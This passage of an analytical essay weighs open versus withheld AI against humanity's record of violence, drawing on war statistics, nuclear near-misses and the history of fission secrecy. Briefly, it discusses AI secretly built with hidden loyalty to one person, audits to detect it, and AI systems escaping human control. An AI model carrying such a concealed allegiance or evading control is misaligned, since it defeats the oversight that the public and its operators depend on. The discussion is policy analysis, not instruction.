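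The AI researcher Yann LeCun is more confident about defense. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares his reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy points out that people can recover from a failure of cybersecurity but get no second chance after extinction. Both men would regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep pace and whether people could recover from the failures. LeCun argues that countermeasures have historically followed each breakthrough, but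 this pattern can't settle whether people could recover, because humanity has survived every failure so far.

### AI as a rescue from other dangers

Some people think AI is more likely to save humanity from itself than to help it destroy itself. Koçak and colleagues found this argument in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to extract each guest's premises and conclusions, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of a sample of 200 arguments. Five guests reasoned that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change already threaten humanity, and that advanced AI could remove these threats or help people deal with them. Ten guests made nearly the opposite argument, that technology is growing faster than human wisdom and will give powerful tools to people who can't use them safely.

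These counts record what guests on one podcast said and don't establish who is right. Koçak and colleagues also looked for where optimists and pessimists about human survival disagree. Roughly 40% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. In principle, more evidence might therefore bring the two sides closer.

The rescue argument uses the gloomy view of human nature as a reason to introduce AI. If people are likely to destroy themselves with the weapons they already have, a world without AI is dangerous too. Suppose the other dangers carry a 0.2% chance of ending civilization each year, and AI would halve it. The risk from those dangers over a century would fall from about 18% to about 9.5%. AI would still make us safer overall if introducing it carried a one-time risk below about 9.5%.

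With the same numbers, however, there is little reason to hurry. If the risk from introducing AI is 5%, waiting ten years is worthwhile if it lowers that risk to 4% or less. A ten-year delay would reduce safety much only if the other dangers were far greater than in this example.

The calculation also assumes that AI would halve the other risks, which depends on the system doing what people ask and on people asking for the right things. But AI is dual-use, and a government could use it to track its enemy's submarines, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" case. Someone who believes humans are unfit for powerful technology has little reason to expect them to use AI mainly for protection.

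Even if they would, the rescue argument supports building AI much more than releasing it. People can take a vaccine without owning the model that designed it. To justify open release, the argument needs a further premise, such as that the model's owners would keep the benefits to themselves or that outsiders would find important uses the owners missed.

### The danger of a monopoly

The fear that the owners would serve themselves is central to the current defense of open-weight models. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published an open letter against early restrictions on these models (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The letter, reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), argued that competition from open models would keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a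 few hands". It conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but held that relying only on closed models is also unsafe, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

More than 270 organizations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. OpenAI and Google joined later, but Anthropic did not. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in favor of open models, points out that many of the companies stand to gain. Nvidia sells more chips if many small developers need them, and Meta's free models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business. The editorial is just as skeptical of Anthropic, whose chief executive opposes a ban but favors chip controls and mandatory safety tests, measures that would suit companies that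 already have the computing power.

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that large American businesses use through developers' servers, which is some evidence of concentration. A large market share can mean high prices and dependent customers, but it falls far short of the power to rule anyone.

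*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might provide that power. People who seize a country have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Leaders who could replace them with AI would no longer need their consent. The danger grows if the AI is loyal to the head of an institution instead of the law, if someone has secretly built in a loyalty to themselves, or if a small group has capabilities that nobody else can use. The self-destruction argument's distrust of humans therefore also applies to the people at the top, who could do the most with a monopoly and have the fewest people to restrain them.

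Sharing the model widely would help with only part of this problem. It would end a small group's exclusive access, but it would also give everyone else the same dangerous capabilities. Whether that restores a balance depends on the capability. If a government uses AI to plan a takeover, an opposition with equally good AI may be able to expose the plan and organize against it. If someone uses AI to make a pathogen, other people's ability to make one protects nobody, and the threat of retaliation would not stop an attacker who is willing to die.

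Open weights also do less to equalize power than they seem to. Anyone can download the model, but a company with a million chips can run far more copies of it than a university with a hundred. If the best models stay closed, their owners have a further advantage that depends on how far behind the open models are. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar put more weight on checks, such as audits for hidden loyalties and access for several independent bodies, so that no small group has sole access to the capabilities. These measures would spread control without giving everyone the model.

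### The guardians are human too

People who would withhold powerful AI because they distrust humans can seem to contradict themselves, since the company or government that keeps it is made up of humans too. The same objection applies to Bostrom's Panopticon, because the officers who would watch everyone are also human.

The complaint is correct, though limited. If humanity can't be trusted with dangerous knowledge, anyone who thinks a particular laboratory should keep the model has to explain why its staff are an exception. The laboratory's claim to be careful isn't enough, because a careless laboratory would make the same claim.

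But the people who would download the model are also human, so if distrust of everyone rules out the guardian, it rules them out too. And the guardian would still have a copy after the release. Distrust of everyone is therefore a reason not to build the system, or to destroy it.

Someone who favors withholding can avoid the contradiction by making the weaker claim that the guardians need not be better than other people if they are few and others can watch them. Suppose that each holder of a model has an independent 1% chance of using it to cause a catastrophe. With three holders, the chance that at least one does so is about 3%. With a thousand, it is practically certain. On these assumptions, each additional holder increases the risk, so having a single holder is safest.

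Advocates of openness can reply that a sole holder would be more dangerous than one of several, because nobody could resist them. Suppose a sole holder has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but each member of a group has only a 1% chance because the others keep them in check. Five holders then carry a total risk of about 5%. The group remains safer than a sole holder until it reaches 23 members, when the total risk passes 20%.

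These figures are invented, so they can't establish the right number of holders, but they show that distrust of humans can count against both a monopoly and universal access.

The best arrangement may also differ by capability. A takeover usually needs time and many steps, so rivals, courts and auditors with access to similar AI have a chance to stop it. They have much less chance of stopping a virus once someone releases it. A developer could therefore give many independent groups access to a model on its servers while blocking help with pathogens for nearly all of them.

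Under such an arrangement, the developer and the government it answers to can still cut people off. Hindustan Times gives this as a major reason to want open weights, since a country that depends on one foreign supplier could lose its AI overnight. Buying from suppliers in several countries would reduce that risk only if their governments were unlikely to act together.

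## Does the record of violence show that humans cannot be trusted?

Whether a few people, everyone or nobody should have powerful AI depends partly on how people have used the power they already had. The first two premises of the self-destruction argument are that human groups have repeatedly used the means of destruction they had and that they are still disposed to do so. Researchers disagree about whether people have become less violent, and about whether the world has avoided a third world war because of a real change or by luck.

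### How much killing did humans inherit?

In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) estimated how violent we should expect humans to be, given their place among the mammals. They collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations, from the Stone Age to the present, and calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species. For humans, this included war, murder, infanticide and execution. The average for mammals was 0.3%, and nearly 40% of the species had some killing of this kind.

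Closely related species tended to have similar levels of violence, so Gómez and colleagues could use the mammal family tree to predict a level for humans. Their prediction was 2%, between six and seven times the mammal average. Humans are primates, many of which kill each other fairly often. Humans are also social and territorial, as the more violent mammals tend to be.

The remains of prehistoric bands and tribes matched the 2% prediction. Most later periods were more violent, but violence fell sharply in modern times, and rates in societies with a state have been below 2%. The data vary a great deal within each period, and studies of skeletons can miss violent deaths because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone.

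In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker also argues that nearly every kind of violence, from murder to war, has become rarer over the centuries. European murder rates, for example, fell by a factor of ten to fifty after the late Middle Ages. But his estimate of prehistoric violence is much higher than that of Gómez and colleagues, with about 15% of people killed by other people. Gómez and colleagues attribute their lower figure to including more populations and giving larger samples more weight.

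Recent figures fit the decline. Even in 2025, the second deadliest year for organized violence since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, violence caused a little over 1% of some 60 million deaths. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people that year, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's latest summary, *UCDP* (2026), and murders kill perhaps another 450,000 a year.

So there is evidence for an inherited disposition to kill, as premise 2 requires, but how often people act on it depends heavily on how they live. Chimpanzees and bonobos are very close relatives but differ greatly in how often they kill. Everyday aggression also doesn't reliably predict killing. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, compared 100 primate species, including humans, and found that ancestry had a stronger effect on lethal aggression than on mild aggression. They conclude that the two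 kinds of aggression evolved partly separately.

### Why averages mislead about war

Pinker's evidence is strongest for everyday violence. A country's murder rate changes slowly because it reflects many separate killings, and no single murderer can change it much. But a single war can kill more people than hundreds of smaller wars.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes the sizes of wars with a power law. Among wars between states that killed at least 7,061 combatants, the chance that a war kills x or more is roughly proportional to x⁻⁰·⁵³. Wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. To illustrate how strange this is, Clauset imagines that the heights of Americans followed a power law but still averaged 1.7 meters. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone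 who passed them in random order would see so many tiny people in a row that they might conclude there were no giants.

Average violence can fall while the risk of the worst war stays the same. Suppose ordinary wars kill 100,000 people a year, and there is also a 1% chance each year of a great war that kills 50 million. The long-run average is then 600,000 deaths a year, of which great wars account for 500,000. Now suppose diplomacy halves the deaths from ordinary wars. There is a 55% chance that no great war breaks out in the next sixty years, and if none does, historians will find that deaths from war have halved. But the long-run average will have fallen by only 8%, because the risk of a great war hasn't changed.

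Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to estimate how much the record leaves out. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that had each killed more than 3,000 people, including some mass killings by dictatorships. The largest were so much bigger than the rest that the best-fitting curve had an infinite average. No war can kill more people than exist, so they adjusted the curve to stop at the world's population. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to today's population, they estimated a true average of about 37 million deaths, compared with an average of 18 million in the conflicts that actually happened.

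Many of the death tolls Cirillo and Taleb used are doubtful. For example, historians think the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people, but Cirillo and Taleb say the number could be ten times too high. To account for this, they repeated the analysis many times with different estimates, or with some conflicts removed at random, and the results hardly changed.

They also object to Pinker's measuring deaths as a share of world population, because this makes old wars look larger and so tends to produce a decline. Clauset adds that it assumes population growth in Canada makes a war in Yemen deadlier. But the share is a reasonable measure of whether civilization would survive. The deadliest conflict by share in Cirillo and Taleb's data is the war of the Three Kingdoms in China, which they say killed 19% of humanity between 184 and 280. If that is right, people have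 passed Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15% of the world's population, without modern weapons. However, the deaths were spread over nearly a century, and the estimate is very uncertain.

### How long must a peace last?

Many historians call the period since 1945 the "long peace" because the great powers have not fought another world war. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, asked whether this peace could be due to chance. His data cover the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 combatants. Large wars, which he defined as those that killed at least 26,625, numbered 19 up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

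He then simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the real starting dates of the wars but drew their sizes at random from the actual sizes, so the underlying danger never changed. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If large wars continue at the post-war rate, it will take until about 2100 to show with the usual statistical confidence that the long peace is more than luck.

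Clauset also put the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century, if nothing has changed. A hand calculation comes close. Wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths begin about 28 times a century. Under the power law, about 1.6% of them reach 16.6 million battle deaths, the figure for the Second World War in his data. The chance of at least one in a century is then 1 − 0.984²⁸, or about 36%. Clauset's 43% is an average over many fitted curves, which allows for uncertainty about how quickly the risk falls as wars get larger.

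However, Clauset acknowledges that a test on only 95 wars could easily miss a moderate improvement, so failing to detect a change doesn't show that nothing changed. Cirillo and Taleb likewise argue that the record neither establishes a more peaceful era nor rules one out. Conflicts that kill at least five million people have come about 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is a little over 50%.

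Other statisticians find a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used methods designed for data with extreme values and detected shifts around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an analysis that also gives 1950 as the most likely turning point, though 1939 and 1965 are plausible. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds little evidence of a decline in raw battle deaths, but finds one after adjusting for population. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to measure. None of these results rules out a much larger war.

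People have declared a lasting peace too early in the past. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, quotes an earlier writer who thought wars were becoming less frequent. A new war had just ended nearly forty years of peace, which the writer called "unparalleled".

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion to Clauset's in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but he saw no long-term decline in how often wars occur or how deadly they become. He calculated that if humans keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance of one that kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. His estimate is lower than Clauset's 43% largely because it is for a war more than four times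 as deadly.

Braumoeller thinks wars grow because leaders don't like to lose, a less fatalistic explanation than the word "chance" suggests. They take one step after another, each of which seems reasonable and perhaps reversible at the time, and the result can be a catastrophic war that nobody intended. Russell thought hatred and rivalry made groups dangerous, but on Braumoeller's account an ordinary reluctance to lose would be enough.

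Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepts most of Braumoeller's statistics but is more hopeful. He argues that trade, democracy, mediation and international organizations have given states better tools for preventing wars with each other. He pointed out that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, which hadn't happened since before Napoleon.

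Events since then have gone against him. Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its data begin in 1946. It also counted a record 65 conflicts involving at least one state, and classed 13 of them as wars, the most since 1992. Russia's war with Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, over three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. Organized violence killed more people in 2025 than the 187,000 it killed in 2024, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). Lebanon24's *العالم أمام رقم مقلق.. 2025 عام الحروب الأكثر دموية منذ عقود* reports that preliminary figures for the first four months of 2026 are nearly double those for the same months of 2025.

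Neither 17 good years nor a few bad ones can prove whether the long peace will last. Even the long peace included a large war about every 13 years. But premise 2 requires only that people remain capable of a very large war, not that violence is increasing, and nothing in these data suggests that they have lost that capability.

### Restraint with nuclear weapons

These wars are an imperfect test of what people would do with a weapon that could destroy civilization, because hardly any weapon in them could have done so. The history of nuclear weapons is the closest test we have. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war in the 81 years since. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using them. The four examples Uppsala University gives of conflicts between states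 in 2025 each involved at least one nuclear-armed state.

This is real evidence against premise 1. Some groups have had a terrible means of destruction for decades, with enemies to use it on, and have not used it. But they came close several times.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and didn't know whether war had begun. According to one officer on board, the captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer, talked him out of it. Historians still dispute how close the captain came to firing.

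On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, not launches. Six weeks later, NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert in case it was cover for a real attack.

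Deterrence is the most familiar explanation for why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. A state that attacks a nuclear power can expect retaliation, so it has a selfish reason to hold back. This fits the Cold War, but it doesn't easily explain why nuclear powers have also not used nuclear weapons against enemies that had none.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that after Hiroshima people gradually came to regard any use of nuclear weapons as abhorrent, and that this helped restrain American leaders in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. The taboo may be weak among the public, though. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. A clear majority approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

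Others give much of the credit to luck. Neither deterrence nor a taboo protects against a false alarm, since an officer who believes missiles are in the air may think he is retaliating. Deterrence and the taboo may still have kept leaders from starting a nuclear war on purpose, while luck in who was on duty may have kept one from starting by mistake.

### Estimating the yearly risk

We can make a rough estimate from the 81 years alone with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at

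(s + 1)/(n + 2).

By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of nuclear use next year, after 81 years without it, is 1/83, or about 1.2%. The rule starts by treating every possible yearly risk p, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. Each year without use makes high risks less plausible, and after n such years the weight on p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of p is then 1/(n + 2), which is 1/83 for n = 81.

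This starting assumption, called a prior, affects the answer. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to risks near 0 and near 100%. It replaces the formula with (s + ½)/(n + 1), which gives 1/164, or about 0.6%, about half the earlier estimate from the same data. The chance of at least one use over the next century is about 55% with Laplace's prior and 33% with the Jeffreys prior. Both are lower than the cumulative-risk formula would give for a constant yearly rate, because further quiet years would be evidence of a lower rate.

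The result also depends on the starting date. These calculations begin after Nagasaki. If we include 1945, nuclear weapons have been used in one year out of 82, and Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%. Excluding 1945 is reasonable if the danger changed once other states could retaliate, but it omits the only time a state at war had nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed enemy to fear.

An extreme prior can make the risk nearly disappear. Suppose someone in 1945 saw a 50% chance that deterrence worked perfectly, and otherwise used Laplace's prior. After 81 years without nuclear war, they would be about 99% sure that it worked perfectly. The close calls are a good reason to reject that prior, since a perfect system would not have depended on Petrov.

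We can also make a separate estimate from the close calls. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If we take one in three for 1962 and guess 10% for 1983, the risk averages about 0.5% a year over the 81 years, close to the Jeffreys figure. But this estimate relies on a president's impression and a guess, and it ignores close calls that governments have kept secret.

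All these estimates cover any use of a nuclear weapon in war, including a single bomb on a battlefield, which civilization would survive. The yearly risk of devastation should therefore be lower.

### Can survivors learn from surviving?

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) raises a more fundamental objection to inferring safety from a past without catastrophe. It argues that people can't find in their own history a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. The record may therefore make such catastrophes look rarer than they are.

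Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, each with a 50% chance of suffering a catastrophe that kills everyone 90% of the time. About 500 planets suffer it, and 50 of those have survivors. The other 500 escape. People are still alive on 550 planets, and only 50 of those planets, or 9%, have had the catastrophe. If the people on all 550 pooled their records to estimate the risk, they would put it at 9% rather than 50%.

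In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that our inability to observe our own extinction biases what we infer from the historical record. In the example, a planet has a 50% chance of a quiet past whether the catastrophe would have killed everybody or nobody. If the catastrophe were impossible, that chance would be 100%. A quiet past is therefore equally strong evidence of safety from deadly catastrophes and from mild ones. Similarly, in the philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad, a prisoner who finds that fifty marksmen have all missed should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have noticed anything if they had hit him.

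The two sides disagree about whether to take our existence for granted. If we do, we should consider only the 550 inhabited planets, of which 500, or 91%, have a quiet past. A quiet past then hardly distinguishes a dangerous world from a safe one. If we count our survival as part of the evidence, as Thomas would, we should compare 100% for a safe world with 50% for a dangerous one, which gives us much more reason to believe we are safe. His view seems more natural for a single planet whose survival was in doubt. It is harder to apply if there are so many planets that some would have survivors whatever the risk.

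For nuclear weapons, the dispute makes little practical difference, because even a large nuclear war would probably leave many people alive to record it. If the catastrophe in the example killed everyone only 10% of the time, 47% of the inhabited planets would have it in their past, close to the true rate of 50%. The problem is much more serious for a technology that would leave no survivors.

### Small groups that wanted mass death

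The long record of nuclear restraint covers only states. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that Bostrom mentions, is the best-known example of a small group that sought nuclear weapons. Its leader preached that a world-ending war was near, and the cult had thousands of followers, a lot of money, and members with scientific training.

The cult first tried biological weapons. In 1993 it spread anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines, and nobody died. It had more success with sarin, a nerve gas, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Thousands more were injured or sought treatment.

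Aum used almost everything it managed to make, and it killed far fewer people than it hoped to because its biological weapons failed. So the fact that no small group has caused a catastrophe is weak evidence that such groups would hold back. The people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual may just have been too rare or too unskilled to cause one. Aum's failure also counts against the most alarming forecasts, since money and trained staff were not enough. But if Aum failed for lack of skill, an AI model of the kind Amodei fears could have supplied it.

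### The silent sky

Some people look for evidence beyond human history. The galaxy contains at least 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilization. One explanation is that civilizations usually destroy themselves soon after they discover powerful technology.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that our failure to find other civilizations may need no special explanation. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying a series of factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Using a single best guess for each factor hides how little we know. In one of their examples, multiplying 100 billion stars by nine factors of 0.1 gives 100 civilizations in the galaxy. But if each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, there is about a 21%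 chance that the galaxy contains none.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" used realistic ranges for the factors that determine how many civilizations exist, and found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Estimates of how often life begins are especially uncertain, spanning many powers of ten. It is therefore unsurprising that we have found no other civilizations, even if civilizations usually survive. Their absence would also tell us little about violence, since a civilization could vanish because of disease or climate, or stay quiet because space travel was too expensive. Self-destruction remains a possible explanation, but the absence of other civilizations adds very little to the evidence from Earth.

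### What carries over to AI

Nuclear restraint is reassuring about AI only if the holders of powerful AI resemble the nuclear states and face similar pressures. Added together, the nine nuclear states have had their weapons for roughly 500 years, with no use in war since 1945. Laplace's rule then gives a risk of about 0.2% a year for each holder. With nine holders, the chance that at least one uses its weapons in a given year is under 2%. With a thousand independent holders, it is about 86%. The Jeffreys prior halves the risk for each holder, but the chance with a thousand holders is still 63%. So the record is compatible with a few governments holding a devastating technology safely for a long time, and also with near-certain disaster if a thousand groups each had it.

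The thousand would also be less cautious than governments if they included a group like Aum. A state has territory that its enemies can strike, and a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen might hope to remain anonymous, so deterrence would be less effective. And if Tannenwald is right, the nuclear taboo grew from horror at the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A taboo on misusing AI might form only after a comparable disaster, and only if people were still able to learn from it.

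The record of violence bears on how much control people should hand over to AI systems. It covers only what humans have done, so it gives no direct estimate of how AI systems would behave if they escaped human control. In 1962 and 1983, machines and procedures brought people close to nuclear war, and at least in Petrov's case a person kept a false alarm from going further. Governments that let AI systems respond to attacks automatically, as in one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, would remove that chance to hesitate, which could raise the risk of war even if nobody became more violent.

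## Did secrecy about nuclear fission work?

Before any government had nuclear weapons, a few physicists tried to stop the knowledge behind them from spreading. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt from private papers and interviews. His account lets us check what each group of physicists knew and what it wrongly believed about the others.

### Szilard's campaign of 1939

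In 1935, years before there was much to hide, Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". His British colleagues disliked secrecy on principle and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the forms he was then considering.

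In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Szilard wanted to keep this work secret, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, Fermi thought the chance of a chain reaction was remote, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

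On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who was likely to try the same experiments. He warned that he might later send a cable proposing that physicists stop publishing. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research, without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed with no cable, so the French assumed Szilard had given up the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

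The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and then asked it to delay printing them. When they heard about the French paper, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons each fission releases, which largely determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

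At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a plan. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing the papers. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that it could work but went along.

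Joliot-Curie refused on 7 April. He believed in open science and, like Fermi and Bohr, thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all. His team needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. The French also thought the secret was already out, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the same discovery first. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, Smyth instead attributes the refusal to a letter that one American had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement.

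The Columbia group then published too. According to Szilard, this decision also rested on a mistake. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the results and concluded that they were spreading, but Szilard had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

Both groups therefore published partly because they wrongly believed that others already knew. A researcher who says "it will come out anyway" may be relying on a rumor. But the replaceability argument also has some support, because two groups discovered the neutrons within weeks of each other. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a nuclear reactor was possible if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons.

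Weart thinks Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success". Joliot-Curie's next paper, on 22 April, put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four (it is about 2.5) and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Silence would have delayed those warnings, but probably by months rather than years, because so many people were working on the problem.

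### The American silence of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its physicists kept publishing. In February 1940, Szilard withheld his paper concluding that a reactor would probably work. Szilard (1940) explained to the editor of the *Physical Review* that the government had shown some interest in the subject for national defense.

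Szilard then persuaded others to do the same. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, held back his thesis. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that pointed to an easier route to a bomb, though Turner had not realized it. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish his measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, but the head of Fermi's department also asked him to keep the measurement secret.

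However, physicists could withhold only what they recognized as dangerous. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process that Turner had described, because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. That July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported an idea much like Turner's to the German army.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organized a better system. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which would approve harmless ones for publication and circulate the rest privately. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, and Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Within weeks of starting work, the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement.

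Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed the agreement of only one country's scientists, who sent nearly all their important papers to a single editor. Germany was also overrunning France at the time, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Breit also protected physicists' careers by promising to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates. APS News (2024) reports that the *Physical Review* printed the withheld papers in 1946. Szilard had wanted to go further and pay young physicists who gave up publishing, since they had not yet established their reputations.

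### Graphite and the German reactor

Fermi's carbon measurement may have been the most important result that the Americans withheld. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was plentiful, while the main alternative, heavy water, was extremely scarce. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured graphite's neutron absorption and concluded that it was too high. The Germans turned to heavy water and never got enough. Weart suggests that if Fermi had published his much lower figure, the Germans might have gone back to graphite, which could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

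Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They reanalyzed the German data and found that Bothe's graphite was unsuitable because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the boron within months. An army review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but concluded that nobody could make purer graphite in practice.

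Petroleum coke was the best raw material for graphite, but German imports from America had stopped in January 1940, three months before Fermi made his measurement. By then, coke of any kind was scarce, and the steel industry needed it. The Americans solved the problem only after they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and gave their graphite orders the highest wartime priority.

The German physicist Werner Heisenberg had also already predicted from theory that carbon would absorb very few neutrons, and his figure matched the one Fermi measured in April 1940. (Park and colleagues think Fermi's figure was so low largely because of errors in his experiment.) Publishing Fermi's measurement would have given Heisenberg's prediction more weight, and might have led the Germans to suspect impurities sooner. But it couldn't have given them the coke, so Fermi's silence probably didn't hold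 them back much.

Secrecy may also have misled allied scientists in Britain. Joliot-Curie's colleagues took their preference for heavy water there when France fell, and the British scientists came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice too.

### What Flerov noticed

In 1942 Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign journals. He saw that the articles on nuclear physics had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. That April he wrote to Stalin urging him to resume the nuclear research that the Soviet Union had suspended when Germany invaded.

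A simple calculation shows why silence can reveal so much. Suppose that Flerov thought there was a 20% chance of a secret bomb project, which would certainly stop publication. If there were no project, suppose there was still a 10% chance that publication would stop, perhaps because physicists had left for other war work. The chance of a project, given the silence, is then

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1),

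or about 71%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the more unusual it is for a field to go quiet, the more an outsider can learn from it. Breit's committee may have weakened this clue a little by letting harmless papers through.

A foreign government could have learned of the secrecy without studying the journals, because TIME magazine reported the "voluntary censorship" and noted that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice.

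It is unclear how much Flerov's letter achieved. Soviet spies had also obtained a secret report by a British committee that concluded a bomb was feasible, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway's history drawing on Soviet records. Stalin decided to restart the research in 1942, but it made slow progress until the war ended.

### The man who also asked for the bomb

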